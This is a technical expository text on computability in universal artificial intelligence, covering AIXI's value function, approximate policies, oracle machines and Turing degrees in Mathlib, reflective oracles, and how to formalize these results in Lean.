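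For example, the sum of two functions that are limit computable in the strict sense may not be, although Leike and Hutter state that the sum of two limit computable functions is limit computable. Let f(x) be √2 + 2⁻ᵗ if program x, which may query the halting oracle, stops after exactly t steps, and √2 if it never stops. A program with the oracle can decide whether f(x) > q for any rational q. If q is below √2, the answer is yes, and if q is above √2, running program x for finitely many steps gives the answer. So f and the constant function −√2 are both limit computable in the strict sense. Their sum is not, because it is positive exactly when program x stops, and no program with the halting oracle can decide this for all programs that use the same oracle.

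The statement about sums, which Leike and Hutter's proof uses, is true under the definition by converging rationals. A formalizer should therefore choose that definition, even though the paper's official one is different.

### AIXI's value function

In round k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ between 0 and 1. The discount γ(k) sets how much a reward in round k counts, and Γₜ is the sum of γ(k) over all rounds from t onwards. The value of a policy π after a history h of t − 1 rounds is

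$$V^{\pi}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\ \sum_{e_t,\dots,e_k}\gamma(k)\,r_k\;\xi(e_{1:k}\mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:k}),$$

where π chooses the actions from round t onwards. The mixture ξ is similar to Solomonoff's prior, but its components are environments, which assign weights to percepts for given actions. The factor 1/Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

The optimal value V\*(h) is the highest value that any policy achieves, and V\*(ha) is the value of taking action a next and acting optimally from then on. AIXI is any policy that always takes an action with the highest V\*(ha).

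V\* is limit computable. If we count only the rewards up to round m, finding the best plan involves finitely many sums and maxima. Rewards are never negative, so the result can only grow as m increases and as the lower bounds on ξ improve. V\* is this result's limit divided by Γₜ times the weight of the history, and lower bounds approach that divisor too. The quotient of the two approximations therefore converges to V\*, though not always from below, as with the prior's predictions. (The argument also requires that a program can approximate the rewards, which the paper doesn't state. Rational rewards would be enough.)

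### The level of each object

Leike and Hutter's tables give each object an upper bound, which is a level known to contain it, and a lower bound on its difficulty. A policy is Σ₁-hard if a program can translate every Σ₁ question into a question about which action the policy takes. The "older value" is an earlier definition of AIXI's value function.

| Object | Upper bound | Lower bound | Universal machines covered by the lower bound |
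|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior | Σ₁ | not computable | all |
| Its conditional probabilities | Δ₂ | neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ | all |
| The prior without programs whose output ends | Π₂ | not Δ₂ | some |
| Optimal AIXI | Δ₃ | not computable | all |
| ε-optimal AIXI | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard for some ε | some |
| Optimal AIXI, older value | Δ₄ | Π₂-hard | some |
| ε-optimal AIXI, older value | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard for some ε | some |

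A policy is ε-optimal if, after every history, its value is less than ε below the best possible value. Values lie between 0 and 1, so every policy is 2-optimal, and the lower bounds for ε-optimal policies therefore can't hold for every ε.

Optimal AIXI with the current value function is also Σ₁-hard for some machines. This doesn't rule out limit computability, since the halting problem is both Σ₁-hard and limit computable. The claim that AIXI isn't limit computable therefore depends on the last two rows.

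To prove that AIXI is uncomputable for every machine, Leike and Hutter suppose that a program computes some optimal policy π. They then construct an environment μ that runs this program and gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows π, and reward 1 in every round after the agent first deviates. Since μ is computable, it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. AIXI follows π, receives no reward, and learns to predict this, so its expected value falls below w. But deviating would have an expected value of at least w, because μ has that weight and would give reward 1 forever, so π isn't optimal.

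If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never ends, optimal and ε-optimal policies are both one level easier to compute. With a computable discount, the optimal policy is limit computable and some ε-optimal policy is computable.

### Why ties matter

A program that can only approximate the values of actions has trouble when two actions are equally good. Suppose α and β are both worth exactly 0.5, and the estimates approach 0.5 from below:

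| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for α | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Estimate for β | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.4995 |
| Looks better | α | β | α | β | α | β |

If this pattern continues, a program that picks the action with the higher estimate switches between actions forever. A rule such as "choose α in a tie" doesn't help, because the estimates are never equal.

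The constant guess α would be right for this one history, but the difficulty is handling all histories with one program. Leike and Hutter show this with an environment that first reveals a number n to the agent and secretly draws a number i, where every i has positive probability. Action β then gives reward 1 in every round. Action α does the same if program n halts on input i, but otherwise the environment ends and gives no reward. So α is as good as β exactly when program n halts on every input. An agent that prefers α in ties has to determine whether this holds, which is a Π₂ question that no limit computable function can decide for all n.

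Since β is never worse than α, an agent that prefers β in ties always chooses β, and this optimal policy is trivially computable. Leike and Hutter write that it is irrelevant how an agent breaks ties, but while tie-breaking doesn't affect the rewards, it does affect computability. The optimal policy that prefers α is not limit computable, but it would be false to claim that no optimal policy for this environment is limit computable.

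This proof doesn't carry over to AIXI, because AIXI's mixture also contains every other environment, and their contributions would break an exact tie. The Σ₁-hardness bound for AIXI relies instead on a clear difference in value. Leike and Hutter build a universal mixture that gives weight 1/2 to a special environment and 1/8 to an ordinary universal mixture. The special environment behaves like the ordinary mixture until it reveals a number n. Then α gives reward 1/2 forever, while β gives reward 1 forever if program n halts and otherwise ends the environment. The better action's value is higher by at least 1/8 whatever the ordinary mixture predicts, so every 1/9-optimal policy solves the halting problem, regardless of how it breaks ties.

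### An approximate policy that settles

If the agent may be suboptimal by up to ε, a program can eventually stop switching actions. It keeps its current action unless another action's estimated value is higher by more than ε/2, in which case it switches to the action with the highest estimate.

For each history, the program's choice eventually stops changing. There are only finitely many actions, so from some stage on, every estimate is within ε/8 of the true value. Suppose the program switches to an action b after that stage. Since b had the highest estimate, its true value is at most ε/4 below that of any other action. Estimation error can add at most another ε/4 to this gap, so no later estimate for another action exceeds the estimate for b by more than ε/2, and the program never switches again. The final action is at most ε/2 worse than the best one, because otherwise the estimated gap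 would eventually exceed ε/2 and the program would switch.

With ε = 0.02 and the estimates in the table, the program switches to β at stage 2, where β is ahead by 0.05, and back to α at stage 3, where α is ahead by 0.04. At stage 4, β leads by only 0.005, so the program stays with α from then on.

However, this shows only that each single choice is nearly optimal, and small losses can add up. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 0.85 and a reward of 0 in every round, each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and ε is 1/4. Taking 0 once and 0.85 from then on is worth 0.765, only 0.085 less than the best value. That is within the margin of 0.125, so a program that starts with the worse action never switches, and it earns 0 in every round instead of 0.85.

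Leike and Hutter's printed proof has the same gap. It rounds the values to a grid with spacing ε/2 instead of keeping the current action. In this example both actions' values round to 0.75, and if ties go to the worse action, the agent takes that action in every round.

The theorem is still true, and using a margin that shrinks each round repairs the proof. If the margin in round t is ε/2ᵗ instead of ε, that round's choice loses at most ε/2ᵗ⁺¹. Later losses count for no more than their full size, so the total loss is at most ε/2. In a proof assistant, the gap would appear as soon as someone tried to derive the bound for the whole policy from the bound for one action.

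*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that some value functions of this kind are even lower semicomputable, but notes that this doesn't directly improve the result about ε-optimal policies. The approximations to two such values can still switch order forever, as in the table.

Even an optimal AIXI may explore too little to discover the best actions in its environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) adds exploration phases. For suitable discounts, the resulting agent is limit computable, and its average shortfall from the best value tends to 0 in every computable environment, including random ones.

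### The two theorems in Lean

With suitable definitions of mixtures, discounts and values, the main results could look like this:

```lean
theorem approximate_aixi (ξ : UniversalMixture) (γ : Discount)
    (ε : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) :
  ∃ π, LimitComputable π ∧ ∀ h, optValue ξ γ h - value ξ γ π h < ε

theorem aixi_not_limit_computable (γ : Discount)
    (hγ : ∀ t, 0 < γ.tail t) :
  ∃ ξ : UniversalMixture, ∀ π,
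    (∀ h, olderValue ξ γ π h = olderOptValue ξ γ h) →
      ¬LimitComputable π
```

The positive theorem holds for every universal mixture, but the negative one states only that some mixture has the property, so replacing `∃ ξ` with `∀ ξ` in the negative theorem would make it stronger than what Leike and Hutter prove. They state the negative theorem for a universal mixture, so a version about universal Turing machines would also need a proof that some machine gives rise to that mixture.

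The negative theorem covers every optimal policy, so it doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties. If a library defined AIXI as a particular function, that function might fail to be limit computable only because of its tie-breaking rule.

The two theorems also use different value functions. The current value function counts every reward the agent receives, while the older one counts only rewards in futures that never end. Suppose α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further rewards. Under the older function, α has value 0, so the agent takes β.

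The older value is also harder to compute. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 per round after action β for as long as it can confirm that program n halts on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the program runs forever on some input, the environment ends there, and the older value cancels all the earlier rewards. The agent therefore has to know whether program n halts on every input. Under the current value, the early rewards still count, so the difference between the two cases can be tiny.

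*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses V for the older value and W for the current one, but their later journal article swaps the letters. A formalizer who combines a definition from one paper with a theorem from the other could easily state something false.

The condition `hγ` requires that rewards always matter, however late they come. Without it, the discount could be 0 after round 100, so only finitely many histories would matter and some optimal policy would be computable. The 2015 paper gets a meaningful result for agents with a finite lifetime by treating the lifetime as an input, so that one policy has to work for all lifetimes. There must also be at least two actions, because with only one, every policy is computable. Leike and Hutter's general assumptions don't mention this, but Lean would require it.

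Another decision is whether to normalise the mixture, which means scaling up the weights so that the environment always continues. The two value functions would then agree, but the agent would ignore the possibility that its environment might end. Discarding the environments that may end is worse for computability, since the corresponding version of Solomonoff's prior isn't limit computable for some machines.

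Finally, the format of the environments matters. Leike and Hutter represent environments as functions that assign weights to whole sequences of percepts for given actions. They point out that the mixture would no longer be lower semicomputable if only the probability of the next percept had to be lower semicomputable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers representing each environment by a joint semimeasure on actions and percepts, which works in general but seems to fail when everything has to be lower semicomputable.

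### AIXItl and the state of formalization

Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the value it will achieve. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and admits only programs that provably never overestimate their value. In each round, it then takes the action of the admitted program with the highest estimate. *AIXI and universal intelligence* lists AIXItl as a practical approximation, but with l = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ programs. For fixed limits, AIXItl is computable because every search is finite. It is only guaranteed to do at least as well, measured by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has such a proof, which doesn't make it ε-optimal. A formal version would need a proof system encoded as data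 and a machine model with a step count.

No machine-checked version of AIXI or these theorems appears to have been published. Milovanov's Lean library contains Solomonoff induction, but Reservoir's description of it lists no results about agents. Reservoir's *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* describes another library, which covers probabilities and expected values on finite spaces and could be used for planning over a fixed number of rounds. To join the two libraries, someone would still have to define a mixture over environments that respond to actions and prove that the mixture's optimal value is limit computable.

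## Oracle machines, Turing degrees and reflective oracles

By the limit lemma, the limit computable functions are those that a program can compute with an oracle for the halting problem. Stating this in Lean requires a definition of computability with an oracle, which Mathlib has. Mathlib's oracles are fixed functions, so they always return the same value for the same query. That is enough for the halting problem, but reflective oracles, which allow agents to reason about each other, sometimes have to return random values and need a different definition.

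### Recursive in a set of oracles

`Nat.Partrec` has eight clauses for building partial recursive functions. Mathlib's documentation page *Oracle computability* adds a ninth, which admits the oracles. In the definition, `O` is a set of partial functions on the natural numbers. Without some conversions between total and partial functions, it reads:

```lean
inductive RecursiveIn (O : Set (ℕ →. ℕ)) : (ℕ →. ℕ) → Prop
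  | zero  : RecursiveIn O fun _ => 0
  | succ  : RecursiveIn O Nat.succ
  | left  : RecursiveIn O fun n => (Nat.unpair n).1
  | right : RecursiveIn O fun n => (Nat.unpair n).2
  | oracle g : g ∈ O → RecursiveIn O g
  | pair  : RecursiveIn O f → RecursiveIn O h →
      RecursiveIn O fun n => Nat.pair <$> f n <*> h n
  | comp  : RecursiveIn O f → RecursiveIn O h →
      RecursiveIn O fun n => h n >>= f
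  | prec  : RecursiveIn O f → RecursiveIn O h →
      RecursiveIn O fun p => let (a, n) := Nat.unpair p
        n.rec (f a) fun y r => do h (Nat.pair a (Nat.pair y (← r)))
  | rfind : RecursiveIn O f →
      RecursiveIn O fun a => Nat.rfind fun n => (· = 0) <$> f (Nat.pair a n)
```

The new clause, `oracle`, admits every function in `O`, computable or not. The other eight work as they do in `Nat.Partrec`, except that the functions they combine may depend on the oracles.

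For example, let K(c) be 1 if program number c halts on input 0, and 0 if it doesn't. With K as the only oracle, a loop can count how many of the first n programs halt by adding up K(0), K(1) and so on. No program can compute this count without an oracle, because comparing the counts for n and n + 1 would reveal whether program n halts.

By June 2026, Mathlib's *Oracle computability* had extended the definition to other encoded types and added `ComputableIn` for total functions. It also contains a substitution theorem: if every function in `O` is recursive in another set `O'`, then everything recursive in `O` is recursive in `O'`, because one can replace each use of `oracle` with a construction from `O'`.

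### Turing degrees and partial oracles

A function f is Turing reducible to g if a program with oracle g can compute f. Mathlib's *Turing degrees* defines `TuringReducible f g` as `RecursiveIn {g} f`. Two functions are equivalent if each is reducible to the other, and a Turing degree is an equivalence class of functions under this relation. K and the count of halting programs have the same degree. The lowest degree consists of the functions that a program can compute without an oracle.

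In February 2026, Park objected on Zulip that Mathlib's Turing degrees weren't the standard ones. In textbooks, an oracle is a set or a total function because it must answer every query in finite time. Mathlib also allows partial functions, and a program that queries one where it has no value runs forever. Mathlib's relation agrees with the standard one on total functions, but its `TuringDegree` has extra members.

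Let g(c) be 0 if program c never halts on input 0, and undefined if it halts. Suppose a program with oracle g computes a total function f. Every run of this program halts, so every query it makes returns 0. The program would therefore compute the same f with the constant function 0 as its oracle. Mathlib has a theorem that anything recursive in that constant function is partial recursive, so f is computable without an oracle.

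Yet g itself isn't partial recursive, because a program for g would halt exactly on the programs that never halt, and no program does this. So the degree of g is above the lowest degree. It contains no total function, because any such function would be computable by the argument above, and then g would be partial recursive. Every textbook degree above the lowest contains an uncomputable set, but this is false of Mathlib's degrees.

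James Hanson asked whether Mathlib had defined the enumeration degrees, a different structure that logicians also study. In the enumeration degrees, a program receives a list of g's values in some order and can work on other things while it waits. This list would name all the programs that never halt, and a program can list the ones that do halt without using g, so the two lists together would solve the halting problem. With Mathlib's definition, g doesn't help solve it. Park had cited a text in which the two structures differ.

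Park wanted oracles to be total and had already made that change in a separate Lean project. Tanner Duve thought that Mathlib's definitions were fine and the names were wrong. Duve suggested renaming the general relation `PartialReducible` and defining the standard one from it:

```lean
def TuringReducible (f g : ℕ → ℕ) :=
  PartialReducible (fun x => Part.some (f x)) (fun x => Part.some (g x))
```

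Carneiro argued against any change and compared the question to vector spaces. Mathlib treats a vector space as a module, a more general structure, whose scalars form a field. In the same way, anyone who wants total oracles can restrict a theorem to total functions. If the definition allowed only total oracles, recovering the general notion would be much harder, and Carneiro wasn't sure it was possible. Palalansoukî added that partial oracles are natural in higher-order recursion theory, but also found Duve's proposal reasonable. Park replied "Fair" to Carneiro's argument.

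Carneiro's argument works well for `TuringReducible`, where a user only has to choose total f and g. It is weaker for `TuringDegree`, because a theorem about all degrees has no f and g to restrict, so the user would have to require that each degree contain a total function. Duve's renaming would have kept the generality and avoided the confusion. As of June 2026, *Turing degrees* still used the old names and built the degrees from partial functions.

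### The Kleene–Post theorem in Lean

Park had come to the definition while proving the Kleene–Post theorem, which states that there are two sets, neither of which is Turing reducible to the other. So the Turing degrees are not linearly ordered.

The usual proof builds A and B in stages, as two growing strings of 0s and 1s. One stage ensures that program e with oracle B doesn't compute A. Let n be the first position that A's string hasn't reached. If some extension of B's string makes program e halt on n, we adopt that extension and give A(n) a value different from the program's output. If there is no such extension, program e will never halt on n, however we later extend B's string, and A(n) can be 0. The next stage does the same with A and B exchanged, and the construction repeats both stages for every program.

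No ordinary program can decide whether a suitable extension exists. In Lean, a classical `if` can still define each stage from the last, but the synthetic proof in Rocq had to describe the stages by a relation.

The proof does need a list of all oracle programs and a way to run the same program with different oracles. `RecursiveIn` provides neither. Its `oracle` clause puts the function g into the construction, so there is no separate program to run with another oracle. A code for an oracle program instead contains an instruction to query the oracle, and the evaluator supplies the answer. The first files of Park's project adapt Mathlib's files on partial recursive functions to programs with an oracle. Duve's repository *Oracle Computability and Turing Degrees in Lean* also contains a universal oracle machine.

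Park offered to contribute the work to Mathlib but worried about the duplicated code. Duve mentioned that Carneiro had once suggested avoiding this by defining the partial recursive functions as those recursive in the empty set of oracles, but that would require a large rewrite of the library. The June 2026 version of Mathlib has both definitions and a lemma that connects them.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

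*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) uses Turing reducibility to study what an agent can gain by rewriting itself. An oracle A stands for everything the agent can consult, such as a database or a teacher. The agent's state includes its problem-solving program, its memory, and the program that proposes improvements, all of which it may replace. Lu assumes that a program with oracle A can carry out each step of this process.

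Suppose the process halts on every input and decides some problem D. Then D is Turing reducible to A, because a single program with oracle A can simulate the whole process, including the steps that replace the improvement program. So the agent can't decide the jump of A, written A′, which is the halting problem for programs that use A as an oracle. This doesn't limit how fast or useful the agent can become. For instance, it could keep adding answers to a table and respond faster every day without deciding any new problem.

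Lu also asks when an agent can stop consulting its teacher. Suppose the right answer for a number is the parity of some unknown subset of its last three binary digits. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and hears 0, 1 and 1. These answers fit both the parity of the last two digits and the third digit from the end alone, and these two rules disagree about the number 1. The question about 6 added nothing, because its answer followed from the first two. If the agent asks about 1 instead, three answers settle the rule for every number, but the agent can know this only if it knows that no other digits matter. Lu proves that no program with oracle A can extract such knowledge from arbitrary code, while a program with oracle A′ can.

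The accompanying Lean project defines oracle programs and proves that they compute exactly the functions in Mathlib's `RecursiveIn`. It also proves the simulation theorem for this model, and that the jump of an oracle is strictly harder than the oracle. A separate file builds one evaluator for all programs with a total oracle, partly from code OpenAI published. A second file proves that no program with that oracle can decide which programs with the oracle halt. A third proves that a sequence of guesses can change at most once on each input but have no computable bound on when the change happens. The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms.

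Lu's appendix lists several foundations that the Lean project doesn't yet cover:

| Open item | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Standard oracle machines | a proof that Lu's programs match Turing machines that can query an oracle |
| Acceptable indices | a computable translation between Lu's program numbers and the standard ones |
| Equivalence of the jumps | a proof that the project's different definitions of the jump agree |
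| Relativised limit lemma | a proof that guesses computable with A converge to exactly the problems reducible to A′ |

The translation of program numbers matters because a bad numbering can make halting decidable, as in Carneiro's example with even and odd numbers. Lu's paper relies on the limit lemma as a classical theorem, so the missing Lean proof is no reason to doubt the result. The project lists its unproved statements and includes a check that fails while any remain, so nobody should mistake a successful build for a complete verification.

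When there are infinitely many oracles, Lu's way of combining them differs from Mathlib's. For example, let the oracle E_j answer "yes" to every question if program j halts, and "no" otherwise. Each E_j is constant and therefore computable, so by one of Mathlib's theorems every function recursive in the set {E₀, E₁, …} is partial recursive. Lu joins the oracles into one that takes j along with the question, so a single query reveals whether program j halts. An agent that can choose which of infinitely many services to consult has the joined oracle, so modelling it with a set in Mathlib would make it look much weaker than it is.

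### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but can't, in general, predict another machine with an oracle. If two agents with halting oracles try to predict each other by simulation instead, neither simulation ends.

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that flip coins and may query the same oracle. Each query consists of a program T, an input x and a rational number p, and asks roughly whether T outputs 1 on x with probability above p. The oracle O gives each query a probability O(T, x, p) of receiving the answer 1. Separate calls are independent, even if they repeat the same query. Let λ(1) and λ(0) be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0 on x when O answers its queries. Leike and colleagues call O reflective if, for every query,

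$$\lambda(1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad \lambda(0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0.$$

Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever otherwise. The oracle must answer 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5. If p is between 0.3 and 0.5, inclusive, it may give either answer, even at random.

Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition. For each program and input there must be a cutoff q, here between 0.3 and 0.5, such that the oracle answers 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above it. They attribute this version to Fallenstein and colleagues, whose conditions don't include a cutoff, although the oracle constructed in their proof has one. A formalizer who works from both papers needs to know which version each theorem uses.

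The cutoff matters for programs with more than two possible outputs. Each output then gets its own cutoff, and Wyeth and colleagues require the cutoffs to add up to 1. Without this requirement, an oracle could treat each of three outputs as certain for a program that never halts.

### Why it must sometimes answer at random

Let T be a program that queries the oracle about T with p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. A version of Kleene's second recursion theorem for oracle programs lets T refer to its own code. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

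If r is below 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so a reflective oracle must answer 1 with certainty, which contradicts r < 1/2. If r is above 1/2, T outputs 0 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0 with certainty, which is also a contradiction. So r is exactly 1/2, which means every reflective oracle must answer 0 or 1 with equal probability for this program.

Sometimes the oracle has to answer with an irrational probability rather than flip a fair coin. If another program asks the same kind of question about itself twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0, it outputs 1 with probability (1 − r)², where r is the probability that the oracle answers 1. By the same reasoning, this must equal 1/2, so r = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. A formal definition therefore has to allow real numbers as the oracle's probabilities, because no reflective oracle exists with only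 rational ones.

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could calculate the oracle's probability for a query about the program itself, to within 1/3, without calling the oracle. This program flips no coins, so its output is always the same and the oracle must answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An error of 1/3 is small enough to tell these apart, so the program can output the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction.

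### Choosing an action with one query

Fallenstein and colleagues use such an oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with utilities between 0 and 1. They define a program E that simulates the consequences of each action and outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2},$$

where u(0) and u(1) are the utilities. On average this is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and takes the action that the oracle names. If action 0 is worth 1 and action 1 is worth 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the better action.

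The simulated world may contain other agents that also make queries. The simulation still ends, because each agent makes a single query and doesn't wait for the others to finish. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Each player's best choice depends on the other's, and the only consistent answers lead both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

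In the previous section, ties kept a program's approximations to AIXI from settling on an action. Here a tie is harmless, because the oracle may answer either way and both actions are optimal. Leike and colleagues prove that every environment computable with the oracle has an optimal policy that is also computable with it, though this policy may have to randomise at ties. They note that deterministic optimal policies typically aren't computable with the oracle, so a formal statement has to let policies return probabilities.

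### The existence proof

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, we look for two mutually consistent functions, query and eval. Query gives the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each question. Eval gives each program a number between 0 and 1, intended as its probability of outputting 1. A program here includes the current contents of its tapes, so a program that has run for one step counts as a new program.

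Given any pair of such functions, Fallenstein and colleagues describe which new pairs are allowed:

- The new query(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
- If M halts at once with output 1 or 0, the new eval(M) is that output.
- If M takes an ordinary step, the new eval(M) is the old value of the program it becomes.
- If M flips a coin or asks the oracle, the new eval(M) is the average of the values for the two possible next programs, weighted by their probabilities.

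A pair that is among its own allowed successors is a fixed point, and its query function is a reflective oracle. By induction on the number of steps, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0. If λ(1) is above p, so is eval(M), and the oracle answers 1. The other condition follows similarly.

A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that a fixed point exists. One of its conditions is that the allowed successors form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two allowed pairs is also allowed. Random answers make this possible. If the oracle had to answer 0 or 1 with certainty, a tie would allow both answers but nothing between them, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

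### Finding one in the limit

Leike and colleagues show how a program can approximate a reflective oracle. They list all queries. At stage k, a candidate assigns each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. To test the candidate, the program runs the machines in those queries for k steps each and calculates how likely each output is. To allow for rounding, it slightly lowers the probability of every answer and counts the remainder as a run without output. The candidate fails if the results already violate a condition for reflectivity.

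Each candidate that passes can lead to finitely many candidates at the next stage, whose values must stay within 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ of its own. The program follows one branch and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. Rounding a true reflective oracle more and more finely gives a branch that never ends, so the search can't run out of candidates. The program changes its choice at each stage only finitely often, and the choices converge to a reflective oracle. An observer never knows whether the current branch has a dead end further on.

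Leike and colleagues describe this as a constructive proof of existence, but their argument that the search can always continue assumes that a reflective oracle exists, which they take from the fixed-point proof. A formal version therefore also needs the fixed-point proof, unless someone finds another way to show that the search can always continue.

One step in the 2016 paper also fails as written, because it requires that the lowered probabilities never decrease from one stage to the next. The rules allow a value to go from 1/2 at stage 1 to 1/4 at stage 2. The paper lowers these by 1/4 and 1/8, so the result falls from 1/4 to 1/8. Wyeth and colleagues repair the step by lowering the values by twice as much, and they extend the construction to any finite number of outputs. Both papers state that the search has exactly two starting points, but there are at least three, since the first query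 can have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Checking the proofs in a proof assistant would have exposed both errors, though neither threatens the theorem.

### Not a halting oracle, with one qualification

Leike and colleagues prove that no single program solves the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one did, it would work with a limit computable reflective oracle. Since a halting oracle can compute any limit computable function, programs could then calculate that reflective oracle's answers about themselves and do the opposite, which is a contradiction.

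Some reflective oracles can solve the halting problem. Take a program T that runs forever on every input. The reflectivity conditions don't restrict an oracle's answers about T, so it may answer 1 for input x if program x halts, and 0 if it doesn't. Wyeth and colleagues proved that any such choice extends to a full reflective oracle. In Lean, the true impossibility statement would be that no single program solves the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Changing the quantifier over oracles from universal to existential would make it false.

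### Grains of truth

A Bayesian player in a repeated game has beliefs about the other players' strategies and learns from their moves. The player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This is easy to arrange for one player but difficult if all the players are Bayesian, because the best response to a class of strategies often lies outside the class.

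Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the set of strategies that cooperate until round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent uses, the best response is also in the set. This is no longer true if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, to the set.

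A much larger class that works consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with a fixed reflective oracle. Some programs don't halt on some histories and so don't describe a full strategy, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. With the cutoff definition, a program can find the filled-in probability of an action by repeated halving. If the cutoff is 0.3, the oracle returns 0 for p = 0.5, 1 for 0.25, 0 for 0.375 and 0 for 0.3125, so the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. One can then list all the strategies and mix them as in Solomonoff's prior, and the class contains both this mixture and a best response to it.

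Wyeth and colleagues distinguish two ways for a program with an oracle to compute probabilities. It can sample, producing each output with the right probability, or estimate the probabilities to any chosen precision. Without an oracle, a program can sample from conditional probabilities exactly when it can approximate them from below. With a random oracle, it isn't clear that sampling gives such an approximation, so they avoid the 2016 paper's phrase "lower semicomputable with oracle access". If the oracle is reflective, sampling and estimating are equivalent for probabilities that add up to 1.

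According to the 2025 paper, the 2016 paper neither fully stated nor proved a solution to the original problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed for players who know the game. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games, where the players use Thompson sampling. They pick a possible environment at random according to their beliefs and act for a while as if it were the real one. The 2025 paper covers both known and unknown games. But Bayesian players in a known game approach an equilibrium only on the histories they experience, because they never learn what would have happened elsewhere.

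### A definition for Lean

Mathlib's `RecursiveIn` can't express any of this, because a program that repeats a query to a function g always gets the same answer. A Lean version needs oracles whose values are probabilities, programs that can flip coins, and a definition of how likely each output is. It also needs these programs as data, since every query contains one. With suitable types for programs and their configurations, the rest could look like this:

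```lean
noncomputable def runProb (O : Query → ℝ) (b : Bool) : ℕ → Config → ℝ
  | 0, _ => 0
  | t + 1, c => match step c with
    | .halt out  => if out = some b then 1 else 0
    | .next d    => runProb O b t d
    | .flip d e  => (runProb O b t d + runProb O b t e) / 2
    | .ask q d e => O q * runProb O b t d + (1 - O q) * runProb O b t e

noncomputable def outProb (O : Query → ℝ) (T : Program)
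    (x : List Bool) (b : Bool) : ℝ :=
  ⨆ t, runProb O b t (start T x)

def Reflective (O : Query → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ (T : Program) (x : List Bool) (p : ℚ),
    O ⟨T, x, p⟩ ∈ Set.Icc 0 1 ∧
    ((p : ℝ) < outProb O T x true → O ⟨T, x, p⟩ = 1) ∧
    (1 - (p : ℝ) < outProb O T x false → O ⟨T, x, p⟩ = 0)
```

`runProb` is the probability that a program outputs b within t steps. When the program queries the oracle, `d` is the configuration after the answer 1 and `e` the configuration after 0. Each call contributes its own factor to the probability, so repeated calls are independent and no probability space has to be defined. `outProb` is the limit of `runProb` as t goes to infinity. The definition of a reflective oracle is not circular, because `outProb` is defined for an arbitrary function O, and `Reflective` then selects the functions whose answers agree with the output probabilities they produce.

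Coin flips could also be modeled as a second oracle that holds an infinite random tape, as Lu does. This is accurate for one fixed tape, but output probabilities would then require averaging over all tapes. Programs that refer to themselves, such as the diagonal machine, also require a new proof of Kleene's second recursion theorem for programs with coin flips and oracle queries.

The existence theorem needs the infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem, but a formalizer interested only in a few agents could avoid it. Fallenstein and colleagues consider n queries about programs that query the oracle only about each other, at most B times per run. They construct a finite game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium gives an oracle that is reflective on those queries. Three players are enough for the diagonal machine, which queries the oracle once, about itself.

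## Stating and proving that a logical inductor is computable

The existence proof for logical inductors starts from a fixed-point theorem and constructs a program. Reflective oracles also exist by a fixed-point theorem, but no program can compute one. Garrabrant and colleagues make their construction computable by accepting prices that are slightly wrong each day, with errors that shrink fast enough not to matter. A formal version must specify exactly what data the program handles and prove that a program can carry out every step.

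### Sentences, processes and prices

The theorem needs very little logic. Its sentences consist of atoms joined by "not", "and", "or" and "implies". For Peano arithmetic, the atoms include equations such as "1 + 1 = 2" and whole quantified sentences such as "some number is its own square". A world assigns true or false to every atom, and the connectives then determine the truth values of compound sentences. So a world may make "1 + 1 = 2" false, and a reasoner with limited time can't rule that world out until it learns that 1 + 1 = 2.

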